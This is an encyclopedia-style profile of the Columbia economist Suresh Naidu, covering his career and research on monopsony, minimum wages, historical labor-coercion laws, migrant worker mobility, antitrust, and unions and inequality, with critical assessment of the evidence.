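# Suresh Naidu: Career, Research and Public Work of a Columbia Economist

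## Education, appointments and early research

Suresh Naidu is an economist at Columbia University, where he holds the Jack Wang and Echo Ren chair in economics and is also a professor of international and public affairs. He studies how the power of employers and governments affects what people earn. He is also a founder of Economics for Inclusive Prosperity (EfIP), a network of academic economists.

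His work falls in three fields. Labor economics is the study of work and pay. Political economy is the study of how political power and institutions affect the economy, and vice versa. Economic history uses records of past societies, such as censuses, court cases and wage reports, to study how their economies worked. These fields overlap a good deal in his research. Several of his papers examine whose interests an old labor law served and how it affected wages.

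The term monopsony comes up throughout Naidu's research. It originally meant a market with a single buyer. Labor economists now use it for a labor market in which an employer can pay less without losing all its workers, and so has some power to set wages. In a perfectly competitive market, a firm that cut pay even slightly would lose its whole workforce to rivals. In practice, workers often stay because they know of few other openings, moving is costly, or legal restrictions make it hard to leave. A market can therefore be monopsonistic even with many employers.

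A natural experiment is a change in law or circumstances that affects some people and not others for reasons unrelated to the outcome under study, so researchers can compare the two groups. Economists cannot assign minimum wages to cities at random, but they can compare a city that adopts one with a similar neighboring city. The weakest assumption is usually that the reasons for the change are unrelated to the outcome. If a city raises its minimum wage because its economy is booming, the effects of the law are hard to separate from those of the boom.

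### Education

Naidu earned a Bachelor of Mathematics in pure mathematics, with a minor in peace and conflict studies, from the University of Waterloo in Canada in May 2001, according to his curriculum vitae (Naidu, 2025). He received a master's degree in economics from the University of Massachusetts, Amherst in August 2004 and a doctorate in economics from the University of California, Berkeley in December 2008. He was also an instructor in economics and political economy at Berkeley, according to *Suresh Naidu*, his profile on the website of Columbia's School of International and Public Affairs (SIPA).

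The University of Massachusetts Amherst was an unusual place to study economics. In 1973, after several mainstream professors had left, it set out to hire Richard Wolff, Stephen Resnick, Samuel Bowles, Herbert Gintis and Richard Edwards, a group that Marginal Revolution's *A short history of economics at U. Mass Amherst* (2013) calls a "radical package". All but Edwards received tenure immediately. The department's acting chairman said in a news report of the time, *UMass Tenures Bowles, Other Radical Economists*, that it wanted to give more weight to the radical perspective. Under the five, the department came to specialize in Marxist economics and in post-Keynesian economics, whose followers regard it as the truer heir to John Maynard Keynes's own writings. UMass Amherst still presents the department as a center of heterodox economics, meaning work outside the profession's mainstream, and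 lists inequality and living wages among its subjects.

Those subjects recur in Naidu's early papers, but he used the standard statistical tools of applied economics and published in the field's regular journals.

### The San Francisco minimum wage study

His first listed journal article, *The Economic Effects of a Citywide Minimum Wage*, appeared in 2007 while he was still a doctoral student. He and his coauthors, the economists Arindrajit Dube and Michael Reich, presented it as the first study of a minimum wage covering a whole city. They studied San Francisco, which had raised its minimum from $6.75 to $8.50 an hour in early 2004, an increase of about 26 percent.

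The three economists surveyed a sample of restaurants in San Francisco and in neighboring East Bay cities, which the law did not cover. They surveyed the businesses before the increase and returned to the same ones nine to ten months after it, according to Reich, Jacobs and Bernhardt (2014) in *Local Minimum Wage Laws*. They estimated the effect as the change in San Francisco minus the change in the East Bay over the same months, which removes anything that affected both places equally, such as a regional recovery. Employers with fewer than ten workers came under the law later, which allowed a second comparison within San Francisco. *Wage and Employment Impacts of a Citywide Minimum Wage*, an earlier report of the study, also used this comparison.

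Pay rose in the affected restaurants, and the gap between higher and lower wages narrowed. The survey showed no detectable loss of employment. The working-paper version, *The Economic Impacts of a Citywide Minimum Wage*, reported that fast-food restaurants raised prices slightly, kept their workers substantially longer and shifted toward full-time jobs, while table-service restaurants did none of this.

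The study found a clear rise in wages and no detectable loss of jobs, but it could not rule out that a fair number of jobs were lost or gained. *City Limits* (Dube and Lindner, 2021), a review of research on city minimum wages, puts the study's estimates at a 14 percent rise in wages and a 4 percent rise in employment. The 90 percent confidence interval for employment runs from a 12 percent fall to a 20 percent rise.

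Later work on San Francisco mostly found similar results. Dube and Lindner's table includes a 2018 study of restaurants in six cities, by Sylvia Allegretto and colleagues, which found a 6 percent wage increase in San Francisco with almost no change in employment. The serious challenge was a 2017 study of Seattle by Ekaterina Jardim and colleagues. It used detailed official records of hourly pay and estimated that low-wage employment fell by about 2.2 percent for each 1 percent rise in low-wage workers' pay, enough to reduce their total earnings. Dube and Lindner replied that Seattle was booming at the time and that rising pay was moving jobs out of the low-wage category anyway. They also cited a follow-up by the same Seattle team, which tracked people who already had jobs and found a drop in hours but almost no effect on whether they stayed employed.

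That reply is persuasive about the size of the Seattle estimate, but less persuasive as a reason to set the estimate aside. The reviewers also have a stake in the findings. Dube co-wrote the San Francisco study he was assessing, as did Michael Reich, whose 2014 report reached similar conclusions.

Monopsony is one explanation for why a minimum wage might eliminate few jobs. An employer with the power to set wages pays workers less than they add to its revenue, so it can pay them more and still gain from employing them. The San Francisco results are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it. Reich and colleagues list other ways businesses can absorb a higher minimum wage, including higher prices, lower profits and savings from reduced turnover. The fast-food restaurants in the survey showed signs of two of these.

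### Laws against recruiting workers in the post-Civil War South

At Berkeley, Naidu wrote on labor mobility. In *Labor Mobility and Economic Development in the Post-Bellum U.S. South* (2008), he found that laws restricting moves between jobs had kept a larger share of Black Americans, relative to whites, in the countryside and in farm work. His second early paper, *Recruitment Restrictions and Labor Markets* (2010), grew out of this period. It deals directly with monopsony and concentrates on one kind of law, the ban on "enticement".

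Enticement meant offering a job to a worker already under contract to another employer. It dates to an English statute of 1351, and by the 1850s it survived in American states only as a minor civil wrong. After the Civil War, every Southern state except Tennessee made it a crime again. Planters who had owned their workers now had to compete for them, and they complained bitterly about losing them to neighbors who offered more.

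An Alabama case from 1885 illustrates how the law worked. Dan Ellington, a farm laborer, was under contract to an employer named Ivey until August 1, but he left on March 23 and immediately took a job with William Tarpley. Tarpley argued that he had not known about the contract, but the state's supreme court ruled against him, holding that ignorance was no defense. A planter who hired a stranger in mid-season was therefore taking a risk.

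Enticement laws were a clever choice of subject for the paper. Sheriffs and courts enforced many Southern labor laws, such as those against vagrancy, selectively against Black workers, so the wording of a statute is a poor guide to what happened. Enticement cases, however, set one landlord, usually white, against another. Naidu argued that courts were more likely to follow the letter of the law in such disputes, and that the size of the fine mattered because the defendants could afford to pay it. Raising a fine from $100 to $1,000 would have made little difference to a sharecropper who could pay neither amount.

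In his model, employers make offers to workers they happen to meet, without always knowing who is under contract. A higher fine makes each offer more expensive on average, so employers make fewer of them. Workers then change jobs less often, and their current employers can pay them less. Their pay also rises more slowly with experience, because part of that rise comes from the chance to find a better job.

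Naidu tested each prediction on different data. For mobility he used work histories from Jefferson County, Arkansas, where a survey in the 1930s had asked farmers in which years they had moved and what position they had held. He compared sharecroppers, who farmed another person's land for part of the crop and usually signed for a year, with people in other positions, including day laborers whom the law hardly touched. In simplified form the equation is:

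$$\text{move}_{it} = \beta_1 \log(\text{fine}_t) \times \text{sharecropper}_{i,t-1} + \text{controls}_{it} + \delta_i + \delta_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

The left side is 1 if person $i$ moved in year $t$ and 0 if not. The terms $\delta_i$ and $\delta_t$ account for fixed differences between people and for anything that affected everyone in a given year. The controls include age and the previous year's position, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the unexplained part. $\beta_1$ then measures how much more a higher fine reduced the probability of moving for sharecroppers than for others.

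Higher fines made sharecroppers considerably less likely to move. In an average year 17 percent moved, and Naidu calculated that doubling the fine from $126 to $252 would have cut that share to 12 percent. Higher fines also made sharecroppers less likely to rise to a better position, such as renting land for a fixed sum. In the published abstract, however, Naidu gives a far larger effect on mobility, a 12 percent drop for a fine only 10 percent higher. The body of the paper implies a drop of about 3 percent for the same increase, and that figure is the better one to use because Naidu shows his working there.

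To study wages, he compared the former Confederate states, which changed their fines at different times, from the withdrawal of Union troops in the 1870s until 1930. A 10 percent higher fine was associated with farm wages 0.11 to 0.17 percent lower. The difference is tiny, but the wage figures cover day laborers and the law mainly bound sharecroppers, so the full effect was probably larger. In the third test, he used the 1940 census and found that pay rose less with age for Black farm workers who had spent their working lives under higher fines. This held in every sample he tried.

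These results are good evidence that the laws had an effect, contrary to historians who have seen them as merely symbolic, but much weaker evidence of how large the effect was. The Arkansas data cover 172 Black farmers in one county and only two changes in the fine. State legislatures also had their own reasons for setting the fines they did, and Naidu concedes that he cannot rule out every other explanation. The wage result held when he allowed each state its own trend. Fees on agents who recruited workers to leave the state, which also served planters' interests, did not rise along with the enticement fines. That makes it less likely that the fines merely reflected a general growth in planters' political power.

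### Appointments, awards and students

After Berkeley, Naidu held a postdoctoral fellowship at the Harvard Academy from 2008 to 2010. He joined Columbia in July 2010 as an assistant professor in both the economics department and SIPA, and visited MIT's economics department in the 2013–14 academic year. After a stay at Princeton in the fall of 2016, he worked with Microsoft Research New York as a visiting researcher and then, in 2017–18, as a consulting researcher. By his own account, he has been a professor since 2018 and has held his named chair since 2023. His home page lists him as on sabbatical for the 2026–27 academic year.

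Naidu held a $50,000 Sloan Research Fellowship from 2015 to 2017. Columbia University's current biography lists him as a research associate of the National Bureau of Economic Research, external faculty at the Santa Fe Institute, and co-director of Columbia's Center for Political Economy.

Columbia's economics graduate students gave Naidu their award for best doctoral adviser in 2015–16. By late 2019, he had been the main adviser for eleven completed doctorates, according to his curriculum vitae from that year (Naidu 2019). One of these students, Elliott Ash, became a regular coauthor on the language of courts and union contracts. Another, Christopher Boone, is now on the faculty at UMass Amherst (*Graduate Faculty*), as is Dube.

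With his newest grant, Naidu returns to studying low-wage service work. Columbia's Institute of Global Politics chose him for one of its 2026–27 faculty awards, Kumar (2026) reported in *Suresh Naidu wins IGP grant for research on global challenges*. The project, "Conditions of Work and Conditions of Care in the Minnesota Long-Term Care Industry", will examine how nursing-home employees' working conditions relate to residents' health. Naidu plans a policy report and a webinar.

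### Collaborators

Most of Naidu's papers have coauthors, and he has worked with the same people for decades. Bowles, one of the five Amherst hires of 1973, works with him on how unequal social conventions arise and persist. Both also contributed, with many others, to a 2009 article in *Science* on how families in small-scale societies pass on wealth. Naidu has studied whether democracy makes countries richer and more equal with Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. He has written with Ilyana Kuziemko about the history of American unions, mobility between generations and why voters changed parties.

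Adam Reich, not to be confused with Michael Reich of the minimum wage study, shares Naidu's interest in how workers organize, and the two have studied strikes and Walmart employees together. Eric Posner has written with Naidu on what antitrust law can do about employers' power over wages. Dube has worked with Naidu the longest. Since the San Francisco study, they have measured employers' power over the wages of online workers and people changing jobs. Their survey of the subject with Sydnee Caldwell, "Monopsony Makes It Big", is forthcoming in the *Journal of Economic Literature*.

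## Studies of employers' power over wages

### The standard formula

In much of his research on monopsony, Naidu tries to measure the labor supply elasticity to the firm, which is the percentage change in an employer's workforce when it changes its wage by one percent. If the elasticity is 2, an employer that cuts pay by 10 percent loses about 20 percent of its workers. A lower elasticity means the employer has more power over wages. In a perfectly competitive market, the elasticity is infinite.

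The standard account of what such an employer will pay goes back to the British economist Joan Robinson, who introduced the term monopsony in 1933. Suppose each worker adds $M$ dollars an hour to the firm's revenue, an amount economists call the marginal revenue product. The firm pays everyone the same wage $w$, and the number of people willing to work there, $L$, rises with the wage. Its profit is:

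$$\pi(w) = (M - w)\,L(w)$$

A slightly higher wage attracts more workers, each of whom brings in $M - w$. But the firm must also pay the increase to everyone it already employs. Profit is highest where the gain equals the cost, which is where $(M - w)\,L'(w) = L(w)$. The elasticity $e$ is $w\,L'(w)/L(w)$, and substituting it gives the formula:

$$w = M \times \frac{e}{1+e}$$

If a worker adds $10 an hour, an employer facing an elasticity of 4 pays her $8.00. The markdown, the gap between what she adds and what she is paid, is $2.00. At an elasticity of 0.1, the employer pays about $0.91, so the markdown is about $9.09.

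Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026), in *Monopsony Makes it Big*, treat this formula as a starting point and discuss at length why actual pay departs from it. A minimum wage may force an employer to pay the full $10, even though most of its workers would stay for less. People may work harder for better pay, or resent earning less than their colleagues, and either gives the employer a reason not to cut wages as far as it could. Some firms compete for staff with better conditions or more recruiting, and others bargain with each worker separately.

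Caldwell and her coauthors therefore distinguish between having power and using it. They cite a study by Daron Acemoglu, Alex He and Daniel le Maire of companies that switched to managers with business degrees. Wages fell, more workers quit and profits rose, while productivity did not change. The earlier managers probably had the same power, but workplace norms had restrained them.

### Mechanical Turk

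Amazon Mechanical Turk is a website where businesses and researchers, called requesters, post small tasks such as labeling images, and registered workers do them for pay. Requesters should have little power over wages there. The site lists many jobs, workers can easily find another one, and there is hardly any labor regulation. Dube (2018) called it a "tough test" for monopsony in conference slides for *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*.

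Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2020), in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, estimated the elasticity in two ways. The first used a large set of task listings scraped from the site. The listings show how long each batch stayed up, but not how many people would have taken a task at a different rate. If workers responded strongly to pay, well-paid batches would disappear much faster than badly paid ones.

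Well-paid tasks may also be longer or duller, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of pay. The economists addressed this with a technique called double machine learning. One model predicted a task's pay from the text of its description and other details, and a second predicted how long the task would stay posted. The economists then tested whether tasks that paid more than predicted also filled faster than predicted. The method works only if the descriptions capture most of what workers care about.

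The second approach avoids that problem by using five experiments that set pay at random. In one, which Caldwell and colleagues describe, workers who had finished a first image-tagging task could tag more images at a rate drawn at random between 5 and 15 cents each. Workers offered higher rates were only slightly more likely to continue.

Both approaches gave elasticities of around 0.1, meaning that a requester who cut pay by 10 percent would lose about 1 percent of its workers. This is surprising because workers can leave with a few clicks. The result is hard to attribute to a flaw in one method, since the two have different weaknesses.

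The experiment does not establish that requesters keep nine-tenths of what the work is worth to them, even though the formula implies it. It measured whether workers who were already on the site and had finished one task would do a little more. Over several months, badly paid workers might stop using the site altogether. In another setting, Ihsaan Bassier and Alan Manning estimated the elasticity at 1 to 2 in the short run and 4 to 6 in the long run. Requesters also may not know how little they could pay and still get the work done.

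Experiments with Uber drivers found similar but less extreme results. Sydnee Caldwell and Emily Oehlsen offered drivers 10 to 50 percent more per trip for a week. Drivers who could also work for the rival service Lyft responded more strongly than those who could not. In *Labor Monopsony and the Limits of the Law*, Naidu and Posner (2021) put the resulting elasticity at only 4 to 5, even for drivers who could change employers by opening another app.

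### Migrant workers in the United Arab Emirates

Unlike workers on Mechanical Turk, migrants in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) faced a legal barrier to changing employers. Even after their contracts ended, they needed their employer's written permission to work for anyone else in the country. Without it, they had to accept the employer's terms or go home. In 2011 the government dropped this requirement and allowed any employer to renew a worker's visa once the old contract had expired, according to *Worker Mobility in a Global Labor Market* (2014), a summary by CDEP, Columbia's development economics center.

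Naidu, Nyarko and Wang (2016), in *Monopsony Power in Migrant Labor Markets*, used the reform as a natural experiment. The new freedom to change employers applied only when a contract expired, and contracts expired at different times, so the economists could compare what happened to migrants around the end of a contract before and after the reform. A worker whose contract expired shortly after the reform could look for another employer, while one whose contract had expired shortly before could not, and this difference had little to do with the workers' abilities. The Emirati government co-operated in the evaluation, according to AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states.

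Migrants already in the country earned more, and more of them changed employers. But firms also kept more of their existing workers, because far fewer migrants left the country. Under the old rules, going home had been the main way to refuse a bad offer. Once other firms could compete to hire the same workers, employers had to make offers good enough to persuade them to stay.

According to Caldwell and colleagues, the reform raised the elasticity from about 1 to 2.5. For a worker who adds $10 an hour, the formula would give a wage of $5.00 before the reform and $7.14 after it.

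New recruits did worse, as employers wanted fewer of them and paid them less. Under the old system, a firm that recruited someone from abroad could expect to underpay that person for years, which helped to cover the cost of recruitment and training. The reform reduced this later profit, so new recruits became less valuable to firms. Those who still came earned less at first but gained the freedom to change employers later. Others lost the chance to come, and how much they lost depends on what they could earn at home. The three economists have since run an experiment on migration from India to the UAE. Naidu lists the resulting paper, *The Costs and Benefits of Guest Worker Programs*, as conditionally accepted for publication.

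The UAE evidence is stronger than Naidu's earlier evidence on enticement fines in the American South because the rule changed on a known date and the economists could measure the elasticity directly.

### Round-number wages and Walmart

Wages cluster at round numbers such as $10.00 an hour, even in payroll records, which don't depend on people remembering their pay. In a 2025 *American Economic Review* paper, Naidu, Dube and Manning asked whether workers or employers were responsible. Workers might see $10.00 as much more than $9.90, just as shoppers see $9.99 as much less than $10.00. Employers would then raise wages from just below the round number, leaving a gap in the data only on that side. If employers were rounding, there would be gaps on both sides. *Monopsony and Employer Mis-optimization Explain Why Wages Bunch at Round Numbers* (Dube, Manning and Naidu 2019), an earlier version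 of the paper, reported symmetrical gaps, which suggests that employers were rounding.

Employers with monopsony power lose little profit from such carelessness. If an employer faces a constant elasticity of 2 and pays 5 percent more than its most profitable wage, the formula's assumptions imply that it loses less than 1 percent of its profit, because the higher wage also brings in more workers. With an elasticity of 10, it loses about 19 percent, because its margin on each worker was already small. Widespread rounding therefore suggests that employers have some power over wages.

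The paper is a less reliable guide to how much power employers have over wages, because its estimate depends heavily on how much profit they are assumed to lose by rounding. An early version put the elasticity at roughly 2.5 if employers lost up to 5 percent of profits, and at between 0.8 and 1.5 if they lost only 1 percent.

The Walmart study, *Power and Dignity in the Low-Wage Labor Market*, a working paper with Dube and Adam Reich, investigates the source of employers' power over wages. Economists usually give three explanations for monopsony: there are few employers, other jobs are hard to find, or jobs differ in ways that matter more to some workers than to others. Researchers can use surveys to help separate these explanations, asking people to choose between hypothetical jobs with different wages and conditions. According to Caldwell and colleagues, differences between jobs, including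 whether workers are treated with dignity, are an important reason why workers stay in their jobs. A cashier with a considerate manager may turn down a better-paid job elsewhere, so her employer can pay her less.

The three economists also found that low-wage employers that introduced their own minimum wages did not worsen working conditions to make up for it. One weakness of the method is that it relies on answers about imaginary jobs, but in a study of work schedules, Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais found that survey answers and actual choices gave similar results.

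### How large are the estimates, and can they be right?

Caldwell and her coauthors collected 73 studies from many countries and industries. The median elasticity is 1.9 and the mean 3.0, and half of the estimates fall between 1.2 and 3.7. At the median, the formula implies that a worker who adds $10 is paid $6.55.

The estimates vary with the method. They average about 2 both in experiments and in studies of firms that had to change their wages for outside reasons. They average about 4 in studies of firms that suddenly needed more workers, for instance after winning a government contract. Those firms may also have recruited harder, which would make workers look more responsive to pay than they are.

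Some results do not fit monopsony well. Natalia Emanuel and Emma Harrington's study of a warehouse company implies an elasticity of about 17, which would leave the worker $9.44 of the $10 she produces. Jordan Matsudaira found that employers could hire more nurse aides without raising wages, as in a competitive market.

The main objection to the large estimates comes from national accounts. If every employer followed the formula, labor's share of national income would be:

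$$\text{labor share} = \frac{e}{1+e} \times \alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ is the percentage by which output rises when the amount of labor rises by one percent. Estimates of $\alpha$ for the whole economy range from 0.63 to 0.81. With an elasticity of 3, labor would receive between 47 and 61 percent of income, and the lower figure is well below its actual share. With the Mechanical Turk elasticity, labor would receive about 6 or 7 percent.

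Caldwell and colleagues raise this problem and reply that labor supply is only one influence on pay. Employers also need workers to put in effort, and they have to respect norms of fairness and obey minimum wage laws, so wages can stay above the level in the formula. The researchers add that the estimates of $\alpha$ are uncertain and partly rest on the assumption that markets are competitive, which is the point in dispute.

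This is a reasonable defense of the elasticities, but it weakens the conclusions that can be drawn from them. If employers use only part of their power, a low elasticity shows how far they could push wages down, but workers' actual losses have to be measured separately. *Antitrust Remedies for Labor Market Power* (Naidu, Posner and Weyl, 2018) estimates that monopsony lowers American output and employment by 13 percent and labor's share of output by 22 percent. For the same reason, these figures are too high to the extent that the calculation assumes employers use all their power.

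### Antitrust law and its limits

Naidu wrote that article with Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research. Antitrust law forbids firms to restrict competition and in principle protects workers as well as consumers, but regulators had looked almost entirely at consumers. Naidu, Posner and Weyl searched a database of antitrust cases since 2000 and found the phrase "product market" in 1,736 and "labor market" in 122. Only ten of the "labor market" cases also mentioned a merger, and courts blocked none of those mergers.

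They illustrated the problem with a merger of gas stations. Regulators would ask whether the merger would raise the price of gas, but not how it would affect the wages of the specialists who maintain the pumps, even if no one else in town employed them.

The proposal was to give regulators the same tools for wages that they already had for prices. They would first define the labor market, usually as a type of work within commuting distance, and then measure how concentrated it was. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of employers' squared market shares. A second test, "downward wage pressure", adapts one that regulators use to predict price increases. If many of the nurses who leave one hospital go to another, a merger of the two makes it safer to hold down pay, because the merged firm keeps the nurses who move between them. The proposal also called for regulators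 to act against employers who collude over pay, and to look harder at agreements that stop workers from joining a competitor.

Naidu and colleagues argued that an employer with monopsony power holds down wages by employing fewer people, so it produces less, which tends to raise prices. This was their answer to a possible defense of current practice, that lower wages benefit consumers by lowering prices. They conceded in a footnote that prices do not rise where other firms can easily make up the missing output.

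In *Labor Monopsony and the Limits of the Law*, which appeared online in 2021, Naidu and Posner were less hopeful about antitrust. Posner wrote on his website that it could "only make a dent" in the problem. They start from the three sources of monopsony. Antitrust can help when the source is a small number of employers. In a simple model of this case, the markdown as a share of the wage equals the Herfindahl-Hirschman index divided by the elasticity of labor supply to the whole market, so it shrinks toward zero as the number of employers grows.

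The other two sources can persist no matter how many employers there are. Naidu and Posner cite a 1971 model by the economist Peter Diamond in which looking for a job is costly and every firm offers the same low wage. In this model, breaking up the firms would not raise wages, because workers have no reason to search when all the offers are alike, and no firm gains by offering more when nobody is searching.

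The evidence they cite suggests that concentration accounts for the smaller part of employers' power over wages. David Arnold estimated that concentration leaves American wages only about 5 percent below the competitive level. In Oregon, Naidu, Bassier and Dube found elasticities of 2.5 to 3 that hardly varied with the concentration of employment.

Naidu and Posner still wanted stricter enforcement, but they thought most of the remedy would have to come from other policies. Some limit what employers can do with their power, such as minimum wages, required benefits and support for unions. Others use public money to offset the effects of that power, for example by subsidizing wages. *Antitrust-Plus* (Naidu and Posner 2020) had already set out these options for policymakers.

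Critics doubt that the evidence justifies even the first step. Truth on the Market's *Labor Antitrust* (2024) calls the research on mergers and wages "not particularly robust". It also points out that the Federal Trade Commission voted unanimously for merger-filing rules that left out a proposed requirement to report labor-market information. *Labor Monopsony and Antitrust Enforcement* (2024) argues that standard measures of concentration may not apply to labor markets, partly because workers acquire skills that are useful only to their current employer. Richard Epstein, a colleague of Posner's at Chicago, rejects the claim that monopsony is widespread and thinks existing law deals adequately with noncompete agreements.

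Naidu and Posner agree with the critics that concentration is a poor guide to an employer's power, and they acknowledge that economists disagree about how to define a labor market. But the critics see these difficulties as a reason for restraint, while Naidu and Posner see them as a reason to rely more on wage regulation and labor law. There is now direct evidence that mergers have caused harm in some markets. Elena Prager and Matt Schmitt found that hospital mergers that sharply increased concentration slowed wage growth, especially where unions were weak.

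## Studies of law, unions and democracy

### Prosecuting workers who quit

Naidu studied enticement laws in the American South, which punished employers who hired a worker already under contract. Britain's Master and Servant Acts instead made it a crime for workers to leave a job before their contract ended, and magistrates could send offenders to prison. An employer who broke the same contract faced only a civil claim. Parliament abolished the criminal penalties in 1875, when Britain had been an industrial economy for decades and courts were still hearing roughly 10,000 such cases a year.

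Naidu and Yuchtman (2013), in *Coercive contract enforcement*, asked when industrial employers used this law and how it affected wages. Their model treats a labor contract partly as insurance. Suppose a mill can pay 24 shillings a week in good years and 16 in bad ones, and the two are equally likely. A worker with rent to pay might prefer a steady 19 shillings, even though the varying wage averages 20. But in a good year a rival mill will offer 24, and the worker would earn more by leaving. The employer then loses the good-year profits that were meant to cover the losses in bad years. The threat of prison keeps the worker from leaving, which makes the steady wage possible.

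If this is how the law worked, prosecutions should have risen when employers were competing for workers. To test this, the two economists measured demand for labor using the prices of what each district produced, which prosecutions did not affect. A rise in the price of iron, for example, made employers in iron districts want more workers but did little for labor demand elsewhere, so the economists could compare how prosecutions changed in different districts as prices moved. Higher labor demand led to more prosecutions in textiles, iron and coal.

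After 1875, wages in counties that had prosecuted more workers rose more than elsewhere and began to respond more strongly to changes in demand. Both results fit the model, in which workers under the old law earned less on average but had steadier pay.

It is therefore unclear how much workers gained from repeal. In the example, the average wage rises from 19 shillings to 20, but the worker now earns only 16 in bad years. Trade unions had campaigned for years to end the criminal penalties, so organized workers, at least, seem to have thought the old bargain was a bad one.

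The most serious challenge concerns the link between demand and prosecutions. Campbell, Brodeur and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Report on "Coercive Contract Enforcement"*, reproduced the original tables and then varied the method. The results held in half of their checks, and the test statistics averaged 74 percent of their original size. Two changes weakened the results. One compared master and servant cases with other prosecutions, because a boom might increase prosecutions of all kinds. The other allowed for good and bad years specific to each region.

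Half is a fairly ordinary score. In a wider study of 17 articles from the same journal, by a team that included Campbell and Brodeur, an average of 51 percent of robustness tests were statistically significant, according to Marginal Revolution's *The robustness reproducibility of the American Economic Review* (2025). That is some defense of the paper but not of its finding, which is sensitive to a sensible test, the comparison with other prosecutions. The wage evidence has a different weakness, because counties with many prosecutions tended to be industrial, and their wages might have grown faster after 1875 anyway.

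Naidu has also studied slavery, the extreme case of legal control over workers. In *Start-Up Nation?* (2017), he, Felipe González and Guillermo Marshall found that Maryland slaveholders were more likely to start businesses than other people of similar wealth, probably because they could borrow against the people they owned. The advantage disappeared after emancipation in 1864.

### Unions and the fall in inequality

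American incomes were most equal in the mid-twentieth century, when union membership peaked. Inequality rose again as unions declined. Schooling, taxes, technology and much else also changed over those decades, and economists had little data on individual union members for the most important years, because the government's main household survey only began asking about membership in 1973, when unions were already shrinking.

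In *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century* (2021), Farber, Herbst, Ilyana Kuziemko and Naidu filled the gap with old opinion polls. Since 1937 Gallup had often asked whether anyone in the household belonged to a union, along with questions about age, race and politics. The four economists combined more than 500 surveys from 1936 to 1986, most of them Gallup polls, with about 980,000 responses.

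The early polls were not representative. George Gallup wanted to sample voters, so he interviewed too few Southerners and very few Black Southerners, most of whom could not vote. His interviewers also preferred to work in pleasant neighborhoods. The economists reweighted the responses to match the census and checked the polls against known events. In the wartime polls, for instance, the average age of men rose by nearly three years because millions of young men were overseas.

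The polls, though flawed, may be more accurate than the unions' own figures. Two rival federations were competing for members and exaggerated their size. One of them, the Congress of Industrial Organizations, investigated its membership count in 1942 and privately concluded that the count was twice the true number. The polls probably undercount union members during the war, when some workers became members automatically and may not have known it.

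Between 11 and 15 percent of households had a union member in the late 1930s. The share roughly doubled during World War II and peaked in the early 1950s. The makeup of union households also changed. In the late 1930s, each extra year of schooling made a person 2 or 3 percentage points less likely to live in one. The difference grew to about 5 points around 1960 and vanished by about 2000. White people were slightly more likely than others to live in union households before the war, but about 10 points less likely in the 1960s.

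Union households had 10 to 20 percent more income than otherwise similar households, an advantage that stayed roughly constant throughout the period. The gains were larger for less-educated and nonwhite families. At their peak, unions were therefore raising the incomes of many people who would otherwise have earned little.

To estimate how much this reduced inequality, the economists calculated what incomes would have looked like without unions. They took nonunion households and weighted them to resemble the whole population in age, race, education and state. Their measure of inequality was the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one household has everything. If $G_t$ is the actual Gini coefficient in year $t$ and $G_t^0$ is the one without unions, the contribution of unions to the change between years $s$ and $t$ is:

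$$\Delta U = (G_t - G_t^0) - (G_s - G_s^0)$$

The Gini coefficient fell by 0.053 between 1936 and 1968, and unions accounted for 0.0125 of the decline, or 24 percent. It rose by 0.144 between 1968 and 2014, and the weakening of unions accounted for about 10 percent of the rise.

The calculation assumes that union and nonunion households with the same measured characteristics would have earned the same without unions. It also assumes that unions had no effect on nonunion workers' pay. But a nonunion employer might raise wages to keep a union out, or workers who could not get union jobs might crowd into other firms and lower wages there.

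Comparing states over time avoids the second assumption because it captures effects on all of a state's residents. It also removes the effect of national changes in technology, provided they affected every state equally. By this method, unions explain 14 to 17 percent of the fall in inequality and 12 to 15 percent of the later rise. The economists found no sign that stronger unions made states poorer.

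Even so, something else might have strengthened unions and reduced inequality in the same states. The final test therefore used two federal policies. The Wagner Act of 1935 gave workers a legal procedure for forming a union, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1937. During the Second World War, the National War Labor Board promoted unions at companies with defense contracts. Both policies were national but affected some states much more than others. The economists measured each state's exposure to the Wagner Act by the number of workers who joined unions through the new elections and large strikes for recognition, and its exposure to the Board's policy by the value of its war contracts per person.

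In states where these policies added 10 percentage points to union membership, the share of income going to the richest tenth fell by an estimated 6.2 points, and labor's share rose by 3.3 points. The same states did not see unusual gains in membership or falls in inequality in later periods. Military production for the Korean War, when the government did not promote unions in this way, had no similar effect.

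The 6.2-point estimate is open to doubt. In the paper's comparison of states from 1937 to 2014, an equal rise in membership was associated with a fall of only about 0.4 points in the top tenth's income share. Unions may have been unusually effective in the 1940s, but war production also created jobs for less-skilled workers, and the New Deal changed much besides labor law. The estimate also rests on only 47 states and two events. Using the Wagner Act alone, the economists could not rule out that unions had no effect on top incomes. They called for "extreme caution" in applying the results to other periods and did not consider this test definitive on its own.

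The case that unions reduced inequality is still good, because methods with different weaknesses all show a reduction. The estimates that unions account for 14 to 24 percent of the mid-century fall in inequality are more believable than anything the wartime test implies. If those estimates are right, most of the fall had other causes.

### The Cold War and the future of unions

Naidu has continued this history with Kuziemko and Danny Oronato in *The Cold War and the U.S. Labor Market*, which Naidu lists without a journal. The Korean War result is a reason to study those years separately. The United States was again spending heavily on its military, but it no longer had the wartime policies that had brought so many workers into unions.

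He turned to the present in *Is There a Future for the U.S. Labor Movement?*, published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2022. About 10 percent of American employees belonged to a union that year, and only 6 percent in the private sector, although polls showed that most Americans approved of unions. History gives little reason to expect a gradual recovery because, as Farber and colleagues point out, almost all the growth in membership took place in two short periods when the federal government supported unions. Long before 1935, strikes had been frequent in the states where membership later grew, but they had usually failed.

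In *Schooled by Strikes?* (2020), Naidu, Alexander Hertel-Fernandez and Adam Reich surveyed people in states where teachers had held mass walkouts in 2018. They compared parents whose children were in school with parents whose children were slightly too young for school. Those with children in school supported the strikes more and were more interested in taking action at their own workplaces, but not necessarily in joining a traditional union.

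### Democracy and economic growth

Unions can also affect incomes through politics, by pressing for higher minimum wages or taxes on the rich. Democracy might have similar effects because it gives poorer people a vote. Naidu examined this with Daron Acemoglu, Pascual Restrepo and James Robinson in *Democracy, Redistribution, and Inequality* (2015). Countries that became democratic collected more tax as a share of GDP, but inequality did not consistently fall.

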